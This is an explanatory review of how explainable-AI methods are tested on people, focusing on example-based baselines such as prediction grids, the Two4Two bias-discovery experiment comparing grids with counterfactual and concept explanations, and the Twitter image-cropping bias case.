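# Example-based baselines in user studies of AI explanations, and whether people rely on predictions or explanations

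## How explanation methods are tested on people, and what they are compared with

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that builds tools to show people why a model behaves as it does. The need for these tools grew with deep neural networks, which reach their answers through too many small calculations for anyone to read a reason off them directly. Many of the tools come with the claim that a user, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, will understand the model better or make better decisions with the tool. Testing that claim requires a user study, which is an experiment with human participants, and something to compare the tool with.

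What a good result means depends on what the explanations are compared with. People who receive explanations might do well because of the explanations, because the same screen shows them the model's answers, or because people tend to go along with a machine that offers any reason at all. A simple alternative to most explanation methods is to show people a batch of example inputs with the model's output for each and let them work out the pattern. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) cites a real case in which ordinary users looked at the output of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm and discovered, without any explanation method, that it favoured white people over people of colour.

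### Classifiers and explanations of them

User studies of explanations cover many kinds of model, including ones that assess loan applications, recommend films or sort text, but image classifiers are the easiest to illustrate. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "sheep" and "goat". For each photograph, the network computes a score called a logit, which is higher for goats and lower for sheep, and it labels the photograph "goat" if the logit is above 0. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a logit s into a probability, which an interface can display as the model's confidence. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, and a logit of 2 becomes about 88%. The label omits most of this information, since photographs at 51% and 99% are both labelled "goat".

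Suppose most of the goats in the training photographs are on rocky hillsides and most of the sheep are on grass. The background is then a spurious signal, meaning that it correlates with the right answer but has no real connection to it. A network can rely heavily on the background and still label nearly all the test photographs correctly, provided they were taken in the same places.

A generated explanation is an artefact that researchers compute from a model to show why it behaves as it does. The main families would treat the sheep and goats like this:

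- An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Over a photograph of a goat, strong colour on the rocks and little on the horns would suggest that the background did the work.
- A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that shows what would alter the output. Here it might be the same goat standing on grass, with the label now "sheep".
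- A concept-based explanation describes the model in terms of properties found in its internal activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as a picture passes through. People usually see a concept as a row of example images with regions highlighted, say five photographs with the boulders picked out.
- A feature visualisation is a synthetic image, optimised step by step until it makes one part of the network respond strongly. For a unit that responds to horns it might be a dense swirl of ridged curves resembling no actual goat.
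- A written rationale gives the reason in words, such as "goat, because the horns curve backwards". Whether the sentence matches what the network computed is a separate matter.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that the most common explanations were based on the importance of input features. These include attribution maps and similar methods for text and tables. Most of them explained single predictions, while a smaller number described the model as a whole, as the weights of a linear formula do.

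### Three tasks with right answers

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. The survey in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people whether each of two explanations made sense, and three quarters answered with a plain yes both times. This is evidence that the text is readable, but it hardly shows that anyone understood the agent better. People's opinions of an explanation can also differ from its effect on their performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on raised their scores on the task, but a questionnaire alone might have led the researchers to rate those explanations, empty ones and none at all as equally good. The most convincing experiments therefore set a task that people can get wrong, and three such tasks recur.

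In forward simulation, a person looks at an input and predicts what the model will output. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's output, so someone who correctly calls an animal a goat is marked wrong if the model called it a sheep. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares three forms of explanation, scores the task this way. There are two ways to score well without understanding the model. First, if a classifier gets 97% of photographs right, a person who recognizes the animals but knows nothing about the classifier will match it 97% of the time by naming the animal. Second, if the classifier answers "goat" 90% of the time, answering "goat" every time scores 90%. *Rules or Weights?* prevents the second by choosing cases so that each label makes up half of the AI's predictions. Preventing the first requires many cases in which the model errs, or a subject on which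 participants have no prior knowledge.

In bias discovery tasks, people say which properties of the input they think the model relies on. Sixt and colleagues have participants mark each attribute, such as colour or shape, as relevant or irrelevant to the model. They generate the images themselves, so they can grade the answers by changing one attribute at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. They prefer this task to forward simulation, which they consider very hard for participants. They also prefer it to asking whether a model is fit for use, because people in their pilot studies approved a model for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

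The remaining task is to judge whether the model's answer is right. A person sees an input with the model's label and either accepts or overrules the label. Their decision is scored against the correct answer, so understanding the model matters only if it helps them tell right labels from wrong ones. A person who always agrees with the model gets the same score as the model, so researchers often look separately at the cases where the model is wrong. High agreement in those cases means that people trust the model too much, while low agreement when the model is right means that they trust it too little.

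These tasks measure different things, so a method could help with one and not another. For example, a heatmap over the rocks might immediately show an engineer that the classifier is relying on the background, but not help a farmer who wants to know whether the animal is a goat.

### What an explanation can be compared with

The possible comparison conditions run from the least information to the most, roughly speaking.

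| Condition | What people have to go on | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The input alone | Does the whole package of prediction and explanation help? |
| Label-only control | The input and the model's prediction, sometimes with its confidence | Does the explanation add anything to the prediction? |
| Placebo explanation | The same, plus a random, irrelevant or empty explanation | Does the content help, or just having an explanation? |
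| Exemplar baseline | Real example inputs, chosen or sorted by the model's responses | Does the explanation teach people more than examples of the model's behaviour do? |
| Rival method | A different generated explanation | Which of the two methods works better? |

When people judge answers, the gains from the upper rows add up. If A is a group's accuracy, the total gain over having no model, A(explanation) − A(no model), is the sum of the gain from the prediction, A(label) − A(no model), the gain from being offered any explanation, A(placebo) − A(label), and the gain from the explanation's content, A(explanation) − A(placebo). A study with only the no-model and explanation groups measures the total but cannot separate the three gains. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses AI models as stand-ins for human participants, acknowledges that it has this limitation. Its control condition contains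 the case and some solved examples but no AI prediction, while its other conditions add a prediction and an explanation together. A higher score than the control might therefore be due entirely to accurate predictions.

A "no-explanation control" can mean either a person working alone or a person who sees the model's label. In forward simulation, where people predict the model's output, the label on the test case is the answer, so the researcher has to withhold it until the person has guessed. Researchers usually reveal it afterwards. In *CoAX* (2026), participants in every condition, including the one without explanations, guess and then see the model's output. After ten rounds, the group without explanations has seen ten inputs with the model's outputs, which is itself a small set of examples.

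Placebo explanations came to this field from social psychology. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, trace them to an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even an uninformative one. Researchers disagree about what counts as a fair placebo for an AI system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mostly used restatements of facts from the participants' instructions, and it rejects random, misleading or false explanations as baselines in general. A random heatmap, for example, can direct people to the wrong part of the picture and lower their scores below those of people with no heatmap. Comparing the real method with that placebo then overstates how much the content of its explanations helps.

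An exemplar baseline gives people another way to learn about the model, rather than a stripped-down version of the explanation. Comparing an explanation with this baseline measures what the explanation adds to people's performance beyond what the model's outputs already give them. For a single case, the output is a label and perhaps a confidence, so a label-only control is enough. For questions about how the model behaves in general, a fair comparison also shows people its outputs on many cases, since anyone who can run the model can get them.

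Comparing generated explanations only with each other does not show whether any of them helps people more than the prediction alone. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared narratives written by a language model with highlighted words, in a task where people tried to spot fake reviews. Its stated purpose was to find the relative effectiveness of the two in that setting, which is sensible for a designer who has to pick one. But as Rong and colleagues put it, when a study compares only explanation techniques, "there will always be one winner explanation".

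### Three ways of showing examples

Researchers use at least three displays of example inputs. They draw on different kinds of access to the model.

The simplest display sorts inputs by the model's output. A researcher runs a few hundred photographs of sheep and goats through the classifier and arranges them in columns by score, from firmly sheep, through uncertain, to firmly goat. Sixt and colleagues used this display, called a prediction grid, as their baseline. If the "firmly goat" column is full of rocks and includes the odd sheep on a boulder, a viewer can guess that the classifier associates rocks with goats. Building the grid requires inputs and permission to run the model, but no true labels or access to the network's interior, so an outsider can build one for a commercial system that returns scores. If the system returns only labels, the outsider can group the pictures but not order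 them.

A different display collects the inputs that most activate one unit, a small component inside the network. Researchers use it to study what that unit responds to, which need not involve the classifier's final answer. They need access to the network's internal activations, which in practice means owning the model or working with one whose weights are public. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) warns that methods which look only at the strongest responses produce overly specific descriptions and miss what the unit does at lower activation levels. For example, the top nine photographs for a unit may all show curled horns, even though the unit also responds, more weakly, to coiled rope.

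The remaining display shows the training examples nearest to the input. A person judging a photograph, for example, sees a few similar photographs from the model's training data. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes the usual method, which is to search the training data for cases that have the same label as the new one and lie close to it. Researchers can measure closeness using the input's raw features or the network's embedding, its internal numerical summary of the input. Both measures require the training set, and the embedding also requires access to the model's internals. Displays vary in their details. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* shows two neighbours with both their true labels and the AI's predictions for them, so that a reader can notice if the model got a similar case wrong.

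Survey writers generally count nearest neighbours, and examples as a whole, as a type of explanation, and Sixt and colleagues call their grid a "baseline explanation technique". The boundary between baselines and explanations is partly a matter of convention. An exemplar baseline differs from the generated explanations above in that every picture in it is a real input and viewers must work out the explanation themselves.

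### An invented case

Suppose researchers test a heatmap method on the sheep-and-goat classifier. They recruit groups of 100 people, and each person predicts the classifier's label for one new photograph. In the group that studied heatmaps beforehand, 80% predict correctly, compared with 60% in a group that studied nothing. By this comparison, the method adds 20 percentage points, and a paper could fairly report that it helped.

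If another group spends the same time looking at photographs with the classifier's labels beside them, and 79% of that group predict correctly, then people can gain 19 of the 20 points from seeing the model's outputs on ordinary pictures. The remaining point could easily be chance, since the standard error of a difference between two groups of this size is nearly 6 points. Each group would need about 13,000 people for a one-point gap to reach two standard errors.

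The heatmaps helped compared with nothing, but the claim that they gave people something the outputs did not fails, or at least has no support. The heatmap group's 80% may owe a good deal to the photographs underneath the colours. But groups with equal average accuracy may still have learned different things. One group might have noticed the rocks and the other the horns, which would matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to repair the classifier. A single accuracy figure would not reveal that difference, which is one argument for using bias discovery as the task.

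### What the surveys counted

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in 0.7% of the papers on explainable AI that it surveyed. The researchers worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, such as "user experiment" or "human feedback". The researchers read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 reported some form of human study.

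The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. The researchers read only the papers that matched their keywords, so a paper that reported a user study but didn't mention it in the abstract would have counted as untested. The search therefore can't support the claim that researchers have tried "fewer than 1%" of methods on people. Suh and colleagues consider the possibility that their search was off by a factor of ten, which would make the figure 7%. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, of which 22% reported user studies. Much of the gap probably comes from the different denominators, but papers with user studies are a minority in all of these counts.

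Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found user studies in 36. Only 25 papers tested the method they proposed; the other studies tested whether counterfactuals in general are useful to people. Of 100 papers that introduced a method, 7 compared it with another method in a user study. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, repeated these figures and reported that researchers had still rarely checked the field's standard measures against real users.

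Most existing user studies have a control group. Mohseni and colleagues found that the majority of study designs use a no-explanation condition as the baseline, often by removing the explanation from an otherwise identical interface. Ma also describes this comparison as common practice, and adds that some researchers use random or meaningless explanations instead, because even these can improve people's opinion of a system. Keane and colleagues say that many counterfactual studies test against no-explanation controls.

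Explanations often fail to beat controls in which people see no explanation or a random one. In the review by Rong and colleagues, about half of the papers that made this comparison found that explanations raised trust, and the other half could not confirm it. For objective understanding, which includes tasks like forward simulation, their table lists about as many null, negative or mixed effects as positive ones. Explanations much more reliably improve people's own sense that they understand the model.

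User studies of explanations usually have a control, but they usually don't compare the explanation method with another source of information about the model. A method should have to outperform such a source before it is credited with telling people something new. Mohseni and colleagues list four kinds of baseline for human-subject studies: no explanation, no AI, other explanations of different type or complexity, and placebos. They don't list showing people the model's outputs on a range of inputs. The claim that studies usually lack this comparison is an inference from how the surveys describe the usual controls, and a direct count of exemplar baselines would be better evidence.

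Examples do appear in these experiments, mostly as one of the explanation methods being tested. Ma describes a study by Wang and colleagues that tested nearest neighbours alongside feature importance, feature contribution and counterfactuals, with a no-explanation control. In another study, Lai and colleagues had people detect deceptive text in separate conditions, either alone or with highlighted features, similar examples or the predicted label. A reader can work out from such a design how a generated explanation compares with examples. But the examples are neighbours of one case, so these studies don't test how people would do after seeing the model's behaviour across the full range of cases.

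### Why the comparison is so often missing

The documented reasons mostly explain why researchers skip human tests or keep them small, and only some relate to the choice of baseline.

One reason papers don't test explanations on people is a belief that the test is unnecessary. Among the papers that mentioned people but did not test on them, Suh and colleagues found some that claimed a method explainable by design needs no human experiment. Others used human-made data to build or check the method and treated that as a substitute for an evaluation. The papers often stated or implied that an explanation in plain language is obviously understandable.

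Other researchers rely on computed measures. The most popular one for counterfactuals is proximity, which treats an explanation as better the less it changes the input. Proximity is easy to calculate, but Keane and colleagues object that it rests on intuition. When Choudhury and colleagues gave 20 people pairs of counterfactuals for rejected loan applications, people preferred the one that proximity favoured in about 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A more principled defence of computed measures, which Mohseni and colleagues attribute to Herman, is that people like simple explanations, so human testing may reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones. This is a fair objection to asking for people's opinions, but a much weaker one to tasks like forward simulation, where a persuasive but false explanation of the model should lower the score.

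Human studies are also slow and expensive, as the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) notes, and in the most common design each added condition needs its own group of participants.

The field has no agreed standard that requires studies to include a particular baseline. Chromik and Schuessler, in *A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI*, found no consensus among the disciplines involved on how to evaluate explanations, especially on the role of human subjects. Ma complains that many studies use their own evaluation methods, which makes results hard to combine. A later review of 73 papers, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, still reports no consensus on whether user evaluation is crucial or what it should measure. Without a standard, researchers are free to choose a weak baseline. Suh and colleagues found evaluations in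 which participants judged whether the new method was more explainable than a baseline with grammatical errors or logical flaws.

None of this fully explains why the exemplar baseline in particular is missing, since a researcher who has already paid for a control group could easily show that group some sorted pictures. Part of the reason may be that researchers tend to classify examples as a type of explanation. Someone designing a "no-explanation" condition will then naturally remove the examples along with the heatmaps, which leaves participants who know almost nothing about the model.

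## Experiments on finding a model's biases: sorted predictions against counterfactuals and concepts

Sixt and colleagues compared a prediction grid with two kinds of generated explanations of the same image classifier, which most user studies don't do. One group of people saw the grid, another saw counterfactual explanations, and a third saw concept-based explanations. Everyone had to say which properties of the pictures the classifier relied on. The grid group got 80.8% of the answers right and the counterfactual group got 84.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The concept group got about 32%, which is worse than guessing.

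### Two invented animals

To grade answers about what a model relies on, researchers have to know what it actually relies on, and with ordinary photographs they usually don't. People also bring their own ideas about photographs. *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, the dissertation by Schüßler, one of the study's two lead authors, describes an earlier version of the study that used pictures of celebrities' faces. Participants reasoned from what they already knew about faces, and the paper did not pass peer review.

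The team switched to abstract animals that nobody had seen before. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) had introduced a program that renders pictures of two such animals, which the later study calls Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stretches outwards on both animals, while the other pair points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy.

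A number between 0 and 1 gives the position of the movable legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48 upward. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so a network can do better than chance there only by using a clue other than the legs.

The program also varies the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture, its position and the background colour. For their study, Sixt and colleagues planted two biases that work differently:

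- Colour was a predictive bias. In the ambiguous band, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Further from the band, the colours gradually evened out. Colour therefore carried information exactly where the legs did not, but in most pictures it had little to do with the class, which made the bias hard to see.
- Shape was a non-predictive bias. Animals that were clearly Peekies mostly had cubic blocks, and animals that were clearly Stretchies mostly had round ones. Near the ambiguous band, every shape was equally likely. A network that already looks at the legs gains nothing from also looking at the shape.

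The background and the posture varied at random.

### Measuring what the network relies on

A bias in the training data doesn't guarantee a bias in the network, so the researchers tested the network on pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute. They recorded how often the predicted class flipped and how much the logit typically changed. They also fitted a straight line to predict the change in the logit from the change in the attribute, and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. When R² is near 1, changing the attribute in one direction reliably moves the logit in one direction, whereas when R² is near 0, the logit may still change, but erratically.

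| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² | Correct answer in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 | Irrelevant |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 | Irrelevant |

The network learned the shape bias even though this wasn't necessary. But shape is a borderline case, because it flips barely more predictions than bending does and moves the logit slightly less. Only R² distinguishes the two. Counting shape as relevant makes sense if a bias is a consistent lean towards one class. Someone who took "relevant" to mean "makes a big difference to the answer" could reasonably disagree, and would lose a point. At least 90% of people with the grid or with counterfactuals called shape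 relevant, so counting it as relevant hardly affects the comparison between those two groups.

### The three displays

All three displays contained 50 pictures in ten rows of five, to keep the amount of visual information equal.

The prediction grid showed ordinary pictures that the network had not trained on. Each of the five columns covered 20% of the logit values, and the labels ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. A viewer can scan down a column to see what the pictures share and along a row to see what changes.

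The counterfactuals depended on an unusual kind of classifier, an invertible neural network, which researchers can run backwards from its internal numbers to a picture. The method has four steps:

1. The network turns a picture x into a long list of numbers, the feature vector z = φ(x). Because φ is invertible, each z corresponds to exactly one picture.
2. A linear classifier computes the logit, f(x) = wᵀz + b. In words, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b.
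3. The researchers add a multiple of the weights to the features, which gives z + αw. The new logit is wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f(x) + αwᵀw, so it has changed by exactly αwᵀw. To reach a chosen logit s, they set α = (s − f(x)) / wᵀw.
4. They run the network backwards on the new features. The result, φ⁻¹(z + αw), is a picture of a slightly different animal, which the network scores at s.

Many changes to z would produce the same logit, and the smallest is a multiple of w. Each row of the display showed one animal redrawn at five scores, so a viewer could see the legs move outwards as the colour shifted. The same network classifies and draws the pictures, whereas many other counterfactual methods draw them with a separate network, which may change things the classifier doesn't respond to. The grid and the concepts also described this network, which labelled 96.7% of test pictures correctly.

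For the concepts, the researchers took the network's activations from about halfway through, where it represents each picture as an 8 × 8 map. They applied matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Of ten patterns, they kept the five that correlated most strongly with the logit, though even these correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.34). Each concept had two rows of example pictures, with the regions that matched the pattern highlighted. The researchers decided against labelling the rows "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" because, with such weak correlations, some Stretchies would have appeared in the Peeky row.

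### Could anything beat the grid?

The researchers first tested the grid alone, because if nearly everyone found both biases with it, the main comparison could not show that another method was better. They preregistered this study and the next, recording their hypotheses and planned statistical tests before collecting any data.

The researchers recruited 50 people with academic degrees through the online platform Prolific. Each person watched three short training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Participants then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and wrote a reason for each answer. The researchers dropped seven people whose written answers were copied and pasted or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 43.

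Of these participants, 86% correctly called the legs relevant, but only 49% said so of colour. Shape, at 74%, was not significantly harder than the legs. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would also give about half correct answers, so the share of people who noticed the colour bias could be lower than 49%. In the earlier test by Schuessler and colleagues, 30 people saw a grid of 150 pictures, and 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. The two studies used different biases and answer scales, but showing three times as many pictures evidently didn't make a faint bias easy to see.

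### The main comparison

For the second study, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people, randomly assigned 80 to each display, and kept 192 after reading the written answers. They expected counterfactuals to do better than the grid, and concepts to do worse.

| Correct answers | Prediction grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
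| Legs' position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

The results strongly supported the prediction about concepts (P < 0.001) but did not support the one about counterfactuals (P = 0.441). Only these two tests, both of overall accuracy, were preregistered.

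The researchers had not preregistered the comparisons of single attributes, which they ran afterwards with a correction for the number of tests. Counterfactuals did better on the legs (P < 0.001) and on colour (P = 0.033), and worse on the background (P = 0.033). These results are worth testing in another experiment, but they are weaker evidence than the planned tests, especially the results for colour and background, which only just reached significance.

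If the differences are real, they affect how to read the overall tie. On average, the counterfactual group was right 91% of the time on the three attributes the network used, and the grid group 79%. On the two it did not use, the figures were 75% and 83%. Counterfactuals helped people catch more real biases but also led them to report more false ones. The overall score counts both errors equally, but an engineer checking a medical classifier would probably accept some false alarms to miss fewer biases. Counterfactuals might be the better tool for that engineer, despite the P-value of 0.441.

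### What the participants wrote

Many people expected that if colour was relevant, it would separate the two kinds of animal perfectly. One participant with the grid saw blue animals of both kinds and reasoned, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color etc". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever display they had. Others looked for tendencies. A participant with counterfactuals wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour", noticed exceptions, and concluded that colour might be somewhat relevant.

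This suggests that people found the grid difficult partly because of how they treat evidence. A sentence in the training video about tendencies and exceptions might have raised their scores, but the researchers didn't test that. In their answers, 51 people in the grid group referred to the network's certainty, mostly to the outer columns and the "unsure" one. Fourteen people were confused when an animal with unmistakable legs appeared under "unsure".

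When the network redrew an animal, the colour of the background also changed very slightly. In the counterfactual group, 29 people saw no change and 21 saw one. Twelve of those 21 took it as a sign that the background mattered, which accounts for nearly all of the group's wrong answers about the background. The researchers measured the change by training a separate network to estimate attribute values from a picture. Along a row of counterfactuals, the background value changed by 0.045 on average on a scale of about 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs and 0.440 for the animal's colour.

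Schüßler interprets this as a failure of communication. Every feature has some tiny influence on a network, so a faithful counterfactual changes everything a little, including the background, which fills most of the picture. The viewer has to judge which changes are small enough to ignore. The sizes of the changes can also mislead, since shape moved by 0.624, more than colour, although the one-attribute tests show that the network relied more on colour.

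The concept group scored below 50% on every attribute, although guessing should give around 50%, so something in the display pushed them towards wrong answers. Thirty-eight participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One of them, looking for highlighted legs, complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Another participant pointed out that a highlight over a whole animal can't separate its colour from its shape or posture. This explains why people were confused about the animal, but it doesn't obviously explain why 81% called the background relevant. One guess is that highlights spilled over the animals' edges because the 8 × 8 map is coarse.

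### How far the result reaches

The study found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the grid and counterfactuals, but a larger study might, so the result does not show that the two are equally good. If each person's five answers were independent, the gap of 3.7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The data would then be compatible with a true advantage of up to about 9 points for counterfactuals, or with a small advantage for the grid. The grid's score rose from 73.4% in the first study to 80.8% in the second, which is twice the gap between the two methods.

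The results are somewhat uncertain because the researchers excluded people after reading their written answers: 9 of the 80 in the grid group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If some of them wrote poor answers because the display confused them, the remaining participants make counterfactuals and concepts look easier to use than they are. In that case, including them would shrink the counterfactuals' small lead and would not improve the concepts' poor result.

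A more basic limitation is that the network used every attribute that correlated with the class in the pictures and none of those that varied at random. A participant could therefore get full marks by noticing which attributes differed between the columns. In real data, some properties correlate with the model's score only because they accompany something else that the model responds to. The grid would show such a property just as clearly as a real bias, while a good counterfactual might leave it unchanged. Researchers can create such a case with Two4Two by correlating an attribute with the class and training a network that ignores it. This study didn't include one, although it would have been the hardest test for the grid.

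The experiment was a very hard test of the concepts, however. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals so that colour and shape occupy the same pixels, and predicted that highlighted regions would therefore fail. They argue that the challenge is realistic, since race and gender also overlap in pictures of faces, and that a method that fails here would probably fail on natural images with overlapping features. That seems right, but it doesn't show that concepts are useless when the bias has its own location, like the rocks behind the goats.

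The study also tested each method with only one interface. The researchers refined the layouts in more than ten pilot studies, but they leave open which design suits each method best. A concept display with sharper highlights, or counterfactuals that suppress tiny changes, might do much better. Schüßler left out heatmaps because he considered them unfaithful to the model and unable to separate overlapping features.

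Schüßler's dissertation draws a stronger conclusion than the 2022 paper. It describes examples as just as effective as other methods for understanding a model, and recommends that practitioners use them whenever possible. "Just as effective" overstates a non-significant result. The recommendation is better supported, because the grid is much easier to produce. It needs only the classifier's scores, whereas these counterfactuals require a classifier built as an invertible network.

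### Other tests of counterfactuals and concepts

The researchers published their program, videos and questionnaire, and invited others to find a method that outperformed the grid. Neither of the two later studies that Schüßler reviews used Two4Two, so the main evidence still comes from the team that designed the baseline. The closest study to a replication is a 2023 one by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which 125 people predicted which of four labels a model would assign. They did about equally well with labelled examples and with concept explanations, but took longer with the concepts. The study reported no test of statistical significance. Both it and the earlier study found that concepts brought no benefit over examples, but only the earlier one found that they did harm.

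The other, by Mertes and colleagues, found that counterfactuals worked better than two kinds of heatmap. 118 people predicted whether a model would label an X-ray as pneumonia, and those with counterfactuals could move a slider to see the image change. The experiment had no condition with examples, so we can't tell whether counterfactuals would have beaten a grid of sorted X-rays.

One older experiment, by contrast, suggests that heatmaps help. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 people ten examples with the model's predictions, and 12 of them mentioned the snow. After the same people saw heatmaps for the same pictures, 25 did. Schüßler notes that the heatmaps always came second, so some people may only have needed a second look. Still, the increase is large, and snow is the sort of bias that a heatmap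 can show. The baseline was also much weaker than a grid of 50 pictures sorted by score, because it had only ten unsorted pictures, and the model had misclassified only two of them.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval counterfactuals, a newer form of counterfactual, using tables of numbers instead of images. An ordinary, or point, counterfactual gives one changed case, such as "with a living area of 95 square metres, the model would have predicted €50,000 less". An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as any living area from 90 to 100 square metres. In an online experiment in early 2025, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Each person received interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals, feature importance scores or, in the control group, the prediction alone.

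In the first part of the experiment, people saw a house, the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price. The interval group made significantly smaller errors than the control group. The other two explanation groups did not, although the point counterfactual group came close to significance (p = 0.079). In the second part, people saw new houses without the prediction and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than another on either question. In the third part, people chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but that difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

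Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations clearly improve both understanding and trust. But the explanations made no measurable difference in the second part of their experiment, a forward simulation task and so the most direct test of understanding. As in *CoAX*, the control group had its own examples to learn from, 20 houses with the AI's predictions.

People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so an explanation could have improved their price estimates in the first part merely by persuading them to stay closer to the displayed prediction. The greater reliance in the last part is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The claim that intervals are better than the other explanations is also too strong, because the differences between the three explanation groups were not significant.

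### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In laboratory studies, researchers tell participants that there may be a bias to find and give them a list of candidates, whereas the people who discovered the bias in Twitter's image cropping had no such warning or list.

In 2018, Twitter began cropping the previews of users' photographs with a neural network trained on records of where people look. The network gave each part of an image a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people are to look there, and the system cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users began to post images of one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person, and reported that the preview tended to show the lighter-skinned one. The most famous image combined Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the crop showed McConnell. Users had no access to the network or its scores, but they could upload any picture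 and see how Twitter cropped it.

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) says the company tested for such a bias before release, with 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups, and found no racial or gender bias. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then repeated the test inside the company with 10,000 trials per pair, using photographs of celebrities. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that this larger test found a difference of 4 percentage points from parity, meaning that the crop chose the white person over the Black person about 54% of the time. The bias toward white people was 7 points among women and 2 among men. With 200 trials the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the company's first test could easily have missed it.

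Users noticed a problem that the company's own test had not detected, but their other findings were more mixed. They also reported that the crop preferred men to women, whereas the larger test found an 8-point lean in favour of women. One user ran a more careful test of 92 trials with standard photographs of faces. According to Yee and colleagues, this test favoured Black faces, possibly because the network responds to contrast. The faces were on a plain white background, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the result.

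People are also more likely to share a striking crop than a dull one, so a collection of viral images is poor evidence of how often such crops occur. A prediction grid filled with randomly chosen pictures avoids this problem. The Twitter case also had no comparison group of users who were given heatmaps or counterfactuals, so we can't tell whether those would have helped people find the bias sooner or understand it better.

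A third complaint shows that people can spot a problem in a model's outputs without learning its cause. Users noticed that some previews of women showed the body instead of the face, and suspected that the network had learned from men's gaze. Yee and colleagues checked 100 images of each gender and found at most three per gender that were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports jersey. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, tried 336 red-carpet photographs of women in front of walls covered in logos, and 138 of the crops centred on the body. The two results are compatible because the second set contained only the kind of picture that had caused the complaints.

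Prabhu and colleagues then looked at the saliency scores, which users of the site never saw. In the bad crops they examined, the highest-scoring point was on a corporate logo, an event logo or a fashion accessory. The harm to the women in the photographs is the same whether biased gaze data or logos caused the crop, but the fix is different, because removing biased gaze data would not stop a network from giving logos high scores. Someone without the scores could still have tested the logo explanation by uploading the same photograph with the logos painted out.

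## Experiments on predicting what a network unit responds to: real images against synthetic ones

Researchers also use images to explain individual units inside a network, and real examples have been a strong baseline there too. In an experiment published in 2020, people predicted which of two photographs would strongly activate one unit of an image classifier. They were right 82% of the time when they could consult synthetic images computed to show what the unit responds to, and 92% of the time when they could consult real photographs that activate it. The researchers had included the real photographs only as a baseline. In a different task a year later, real and synthetic images helped people about equally, and neither helped much.

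### How to draw what a unit responds to

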